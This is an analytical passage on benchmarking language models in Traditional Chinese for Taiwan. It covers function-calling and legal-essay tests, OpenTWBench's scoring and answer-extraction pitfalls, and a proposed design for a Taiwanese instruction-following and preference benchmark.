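The Breeze 2 report also includes a test of function calling, which a program can score. A model receives a request and a list of functions, such as one that looks up the weather, and has to write the correct call or recognize that no function fits. A checker either compares the call with the expected one or runs it and compares the results. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests this in English, and Lee and colleagues translated it into Traditional Chinese.

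| Model | English | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 81% |
| Breeze2 8B | 87% | 80% |
| Gorilla-v2 7B | 86% | 76% |
| Breeze2 3B | 82% | 75% |

All four models lost between 6 and 10 points. Some of this loss could come from the answer key. If a Chinese request mentions 臺北 and the key expects "Taipei", a model that copies the name from the request fails. A Taiwanese booking system, however, might need the Chinese name. A localized version would have to specify the expected language and calendar for every value.

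TW-LegalBench tests longer writing with 117 essay questions from Taiwan's 2020 to 2024 exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors, along with the official marking guides. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the essays. For each point in the guide, they classify the essay's treatment as correct, partly correct, wrong or missing, and award marks within a fixed range. For example, a correct treatment earns 70–100% of the marks and a partly correct one 30–70%. The team then adds up the marks separately, because a model's scores are less stable when it gives a whole essay a single score.

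Chen and colleagues call this method validated, but the evidence comes from another study, in which AI grades for law essays had correlations of 0.78 to 0.93 with those of human experts. They did not compare their own AI judges with Taiwanese examiners. An AI judge that gave every model 10% too many marks could still correlate very highly with examiners, but it would let too many models pass. This matters because one of the paper's main results is that five of the 13 models passed the bar exam. None passed the exam for judges and prosecutors.

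The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the marks. Qwen3-235B had the highest exam score, but the judges marked 115 of its 580 points as correct, compared with 166 for GPT-5. If every point had equal weight and each label earned the middle of its range, GPT-5 would have 42% of the marks and Qwen 37%. Differences in weight could explain this, as could the omission of 2020 from the exam scores. GPT-5 and Claude also graded their own essays, though this doesn't seem to have put either ahead of Qwen.

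Essays can reveal differences between models that score similarly on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B scored 66% and 69% on TW-LegalBench's multiple-choice questions, but Qwen's essays made more than twice as many correct points as GPT-4o's. Taiwan's best-known knowledge tests, TMMLU+ and TMLU, consist mostly or entirely of multiple-choice questions. TMMLU+ has about 22,000 of them in 66 subjects, and TMLU's sources range from school civics to the bar exam. These tests can measure a model's knowledge of facts about Taiwan, but not its ability to use those facts in a useful letter.

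### Measurement lessons from OpenTWBench

OpenTWBench, from October 2026, is also a multiple-choice knowledge test. One part has about 254,000 scored questions from national exams, and the other has 1,696 questions about everyday life, such as whether passengers may drink water on the metro. Its developers also measured how much their own methods affected the scores, which makes it useful to anyone building a Chinese benchmark.

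To keep mainland vocabulary out of the everyday questions, Huang and colleagues made a list of forbidden words such as 網絡 and 軟件. They put a word on the strict list only if it never occurred in 4.4 million characters of Taiwanese prose or in the exam questions. This rule keeps words like 質量, which have a normal Taiwanese meaning, off the list. It should also prevent false alarms caused by the lack of spaces between words. For example, Hong Kong's word for a taxi, 的士, occurs by chance in 勇敢的士兵 ("brave soldiers"). However, a list this strict can't catch a word like 項目 when a writer uses it in the mainland sense.

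Filters can delete good questions and also miss faulty ones. A loose search for 圖 ("figure"), meant to find questions with missing pictures, wrongly deleted questions about 圖書 ("books"). The corrected filter removed 6,113 questions but left in others that depended on missing material. After reviewing all 148 subjects, the team withdrew 2,180 more, which it could not have found by checking only the questions the filter deleted.

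The everyday questions are based on Taiwan.md, a community-written collection of articles. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, drafted the questions and answer options and marked one option as correct. A model judge then checked each marked answer against the article, and the team dropped the 256 of 2,939 questions that failed. Huang and colleagues state that no model writes the correct answers; the facts do come from people, but a model chose which option they supported. The exam questions have official answer keys, which agreed in 99.91% of the cases where a question appeared more than once.

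### How a program reads the answer

The largest effect came from how the program found a model's answer. One model scored 20.8% on a civics test when the program searched ordinary text for an option letter, and 93.9% on the same questions when the instructions asked the model to put its final letter in a marked box. The first method once extracted the letter W, which wasn't one of the options. Because the model and questions were the same, a difference in knowledge can't explain the 73-point gap. This is one model on one subject, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

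Requiring a box can also hide a model's knowledge. Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, a Taiwanese model, scored 16.5% on a sample of the exams because it boxed only 32.2% of its answers. About 51% of its boxed answers were therefore correct, close to the 47.9% it scored when the program also searched its text for answers. The 16.5% score is very misleading as a measure of the model's knowledge of Taiwanese law, but the missing boxes matter to a developer who needs answers in a fixed format.

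Until 14 October 2026, OpenTWBench's public leaderboard used the text search whenever a model hadn't used the box. Models that ignored the format were therefore scored more leniently than those that followed it. Correcting this changed 185 of the 215 published scores, 49 of them by more than ten points. The leaderboard now shows both scores. This is also the best solution for instruction-following tests.

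Removing one character from the instructions moved Mistral Large from last place to first. The original instructions showed 甲, the first in a traditional series used to label items, as a placeholder inside the answer box. Mistral Large copied this style, answering with 甲, 乙, 丙 and 丁 instead of A, B, C and D, and scored 58.2%. After the team removed the placeholder, the model scored 83.9%. Qwen3.8-27B received the same placeholder but lost only 17 of its 60,389 responses.

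The team had predicted the higher score almost exactly, at 83.4%, by converting the Chinese labels in the saved responses to letters. Saving every response therefore lets researchers correct such a mistake without rerunning the model. A sudden drop in the share of answers the program can parse is also a useful warning, as long as someone checks the answers it couldn't parse before publishing the score.

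### Judges that approve everything and questions that become easy

An early version of the project used three model judges and kept a question only if all three approved it. One judge approved 99% of the questions, another 92%, and the third 36%. The project must have kept between 27% and 36% of the questions, so whether a question was kept depended almost entirely on the third judge.

Huang and colleagues then tested ten candidate judges on questions with deliberate errors, such as a wrong answer key or an invented fact. They report that every competent candidate caught all the errors, and that the judges disagreed only on subjective matters, such as whether a question was interesting. This test is a good way to reject careless judges, but it can't show whether a judge shares Taiwanese readers' taste, which anyone building a preference benchmark also needs to know.

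The everyday questions quickly became easier for the best models. The team had selected them from a larger set, keeping those that at least one of seven models got wrong, and those seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the selected questions. The team fixed this selection on 24 August 2026 and estimates that the range held for about six weeks. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard had scored above it, and the best had reached 91.6%. All seven original models had open weights, so some closed models might have exceeded the range from the start. A description such as "difficult for current models" therefore needs a date, although the questions still separate weaker models from stronger ones.

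Models adapted for Taiwan also did relatively better on everyday questions than on exams. Gemma-3-4B-T1, a small Taiwanese version of a Google model, scored 46.2% on everyday life, close to the 46.9% of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, but was 20 points behind it on the exams. The two parts otherwise ranked the models almost identically (ρ = 0.97), so a benchmark builder could easily have concluded that the everyday questions were unnecessary.

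### What a builder can start from

Little material exists for testing verifiable instructions in Traditional Chinese. Huang and colleagues have built an instruction-following test, but as of October 2026 they were keeping it for a second release. Marco-Bench-MIF has only one Chinese version of IFEval. *MM-IFEval-Pro* notes that M-IFEval left rules specific to Chinese largely unexplored. The Chinese checkers in *MM-IFEval-Pro* are a good starting point, but a set for Taiwan also needs checks for script, vocabulary and calendar.

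The Traditional Chinese version of M-RewardBench is a larger test for reward models, but native speakers checked the translated labels in only three other languages. Before relying on it, a team should have Taiwanese readers judge about 200 of the pairs without seeing the labels.

Lin and Chen collected 20,000 pieces of feedback from users of their Taiwanese chatbot, but used this feedback for training. Users marked single responses as good or bad, and Lin and Chen kept only the good ones, so the data contains no preference pairs. Training on these responses raised the 7B model's average on a set of mostly knowledge and reading tests from 47.44% to 47.62%. The tests weren't designed to measure whether users liked the answers, so the small gain doesn't show that the feedback was useless.

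Before commissioning anything new, a team should also look for a Traditional Chinese translation of Arena-Hard and for any Taiwanese site where people vote on model responses. Arena's public votes could be another source. A prompt in Traditional characters probably comes from Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macau, and words like 軟體 ("software") can help identify the Taiwanese ones.

### A possible Taiwanese benchmark

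The following untested design is inferred from these studies. For instruction following, a team could translate about 300 IFEval prompts directly from English, so that scores can be compared with English ones, and write another 200 about Taiwanese life. Writing these 200 would take about 117 to 177 hours at the pace of the IFEval-Hi annotators. The team could also generate some of them from existing passages.

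Some of the new prompts could use instructions that make sense only in Taiwan:

| Instruction | What the checker looks for | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Write all dates in the Minguo calendar | 民國 with the correct year | The year may be in Chinese numerals |
| Use Taiwanese quotation marks | pairs of 「 and 」 | Quotations inside quotations use 『 and 』 |
| Show pronunciation in Zhuyin, the phonetic script taught in Taiwanese schools | Zhuyin symbols | The symbol ㄧ looks like 一 ("one") |
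| Write an amount as on a cheque | formal numerals such as 壹 and 貳 | "Three" can be 參 or 叁 |
| Use no Simplified characters | characters that exist only in Simplified Chinese | 后, 里 and 台 are also valid Traditional characters |

A Taiwanese speaker would write test responses for each checker, including the complications in the table, and two speakers would review every prompt.

To measure preferences, the team could compare five models using both local prompts and everyday requests. By the earlier formula, detecting a 55% win rate between any two of them requires about 3,120 independent votes. If each person casts ten votes, and one person's votes have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the total rises to about 5,900 votes from 590 people. Recruiting that many should be feasible in Taiwan, since the Basque arena attracted almost three times as many people in two weeks. As in that arena,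 voters should judge content and language separately, so that good advice in mainland vocabulary still gets credit for its content.

A small set of response pairs could test whether a reward model distinguishes Taiwanese from mainland usage. Each pair would contain the same response twice, once with Taiwanese words such as 軟體 and once with their mainland equivalents. At least three Taiwanese readers would first confirm which version they prefer. With 200 pairs, the margin of error would be about seven points, and an accuracy near 50% would show that the reward model is largely insensitive to the difference. The same pairs could test a model judge.

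A judge's ratings would also have to match people's ratings on a sample of ordinary answers, and the judge would have to catch deliberate errors such as a Minguo year that is off by one. Political content needs a separate check. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, in Chinese and in English. By the test's standard, GPT-5.2 answered all ten correctly in both languages, while Kimi K2.5 answered two correctly in Chinese and one in English. Ten questions are too few for a precise ranking, but a difference that large could affect how a judge grades an answer about Taiwanese institutions.
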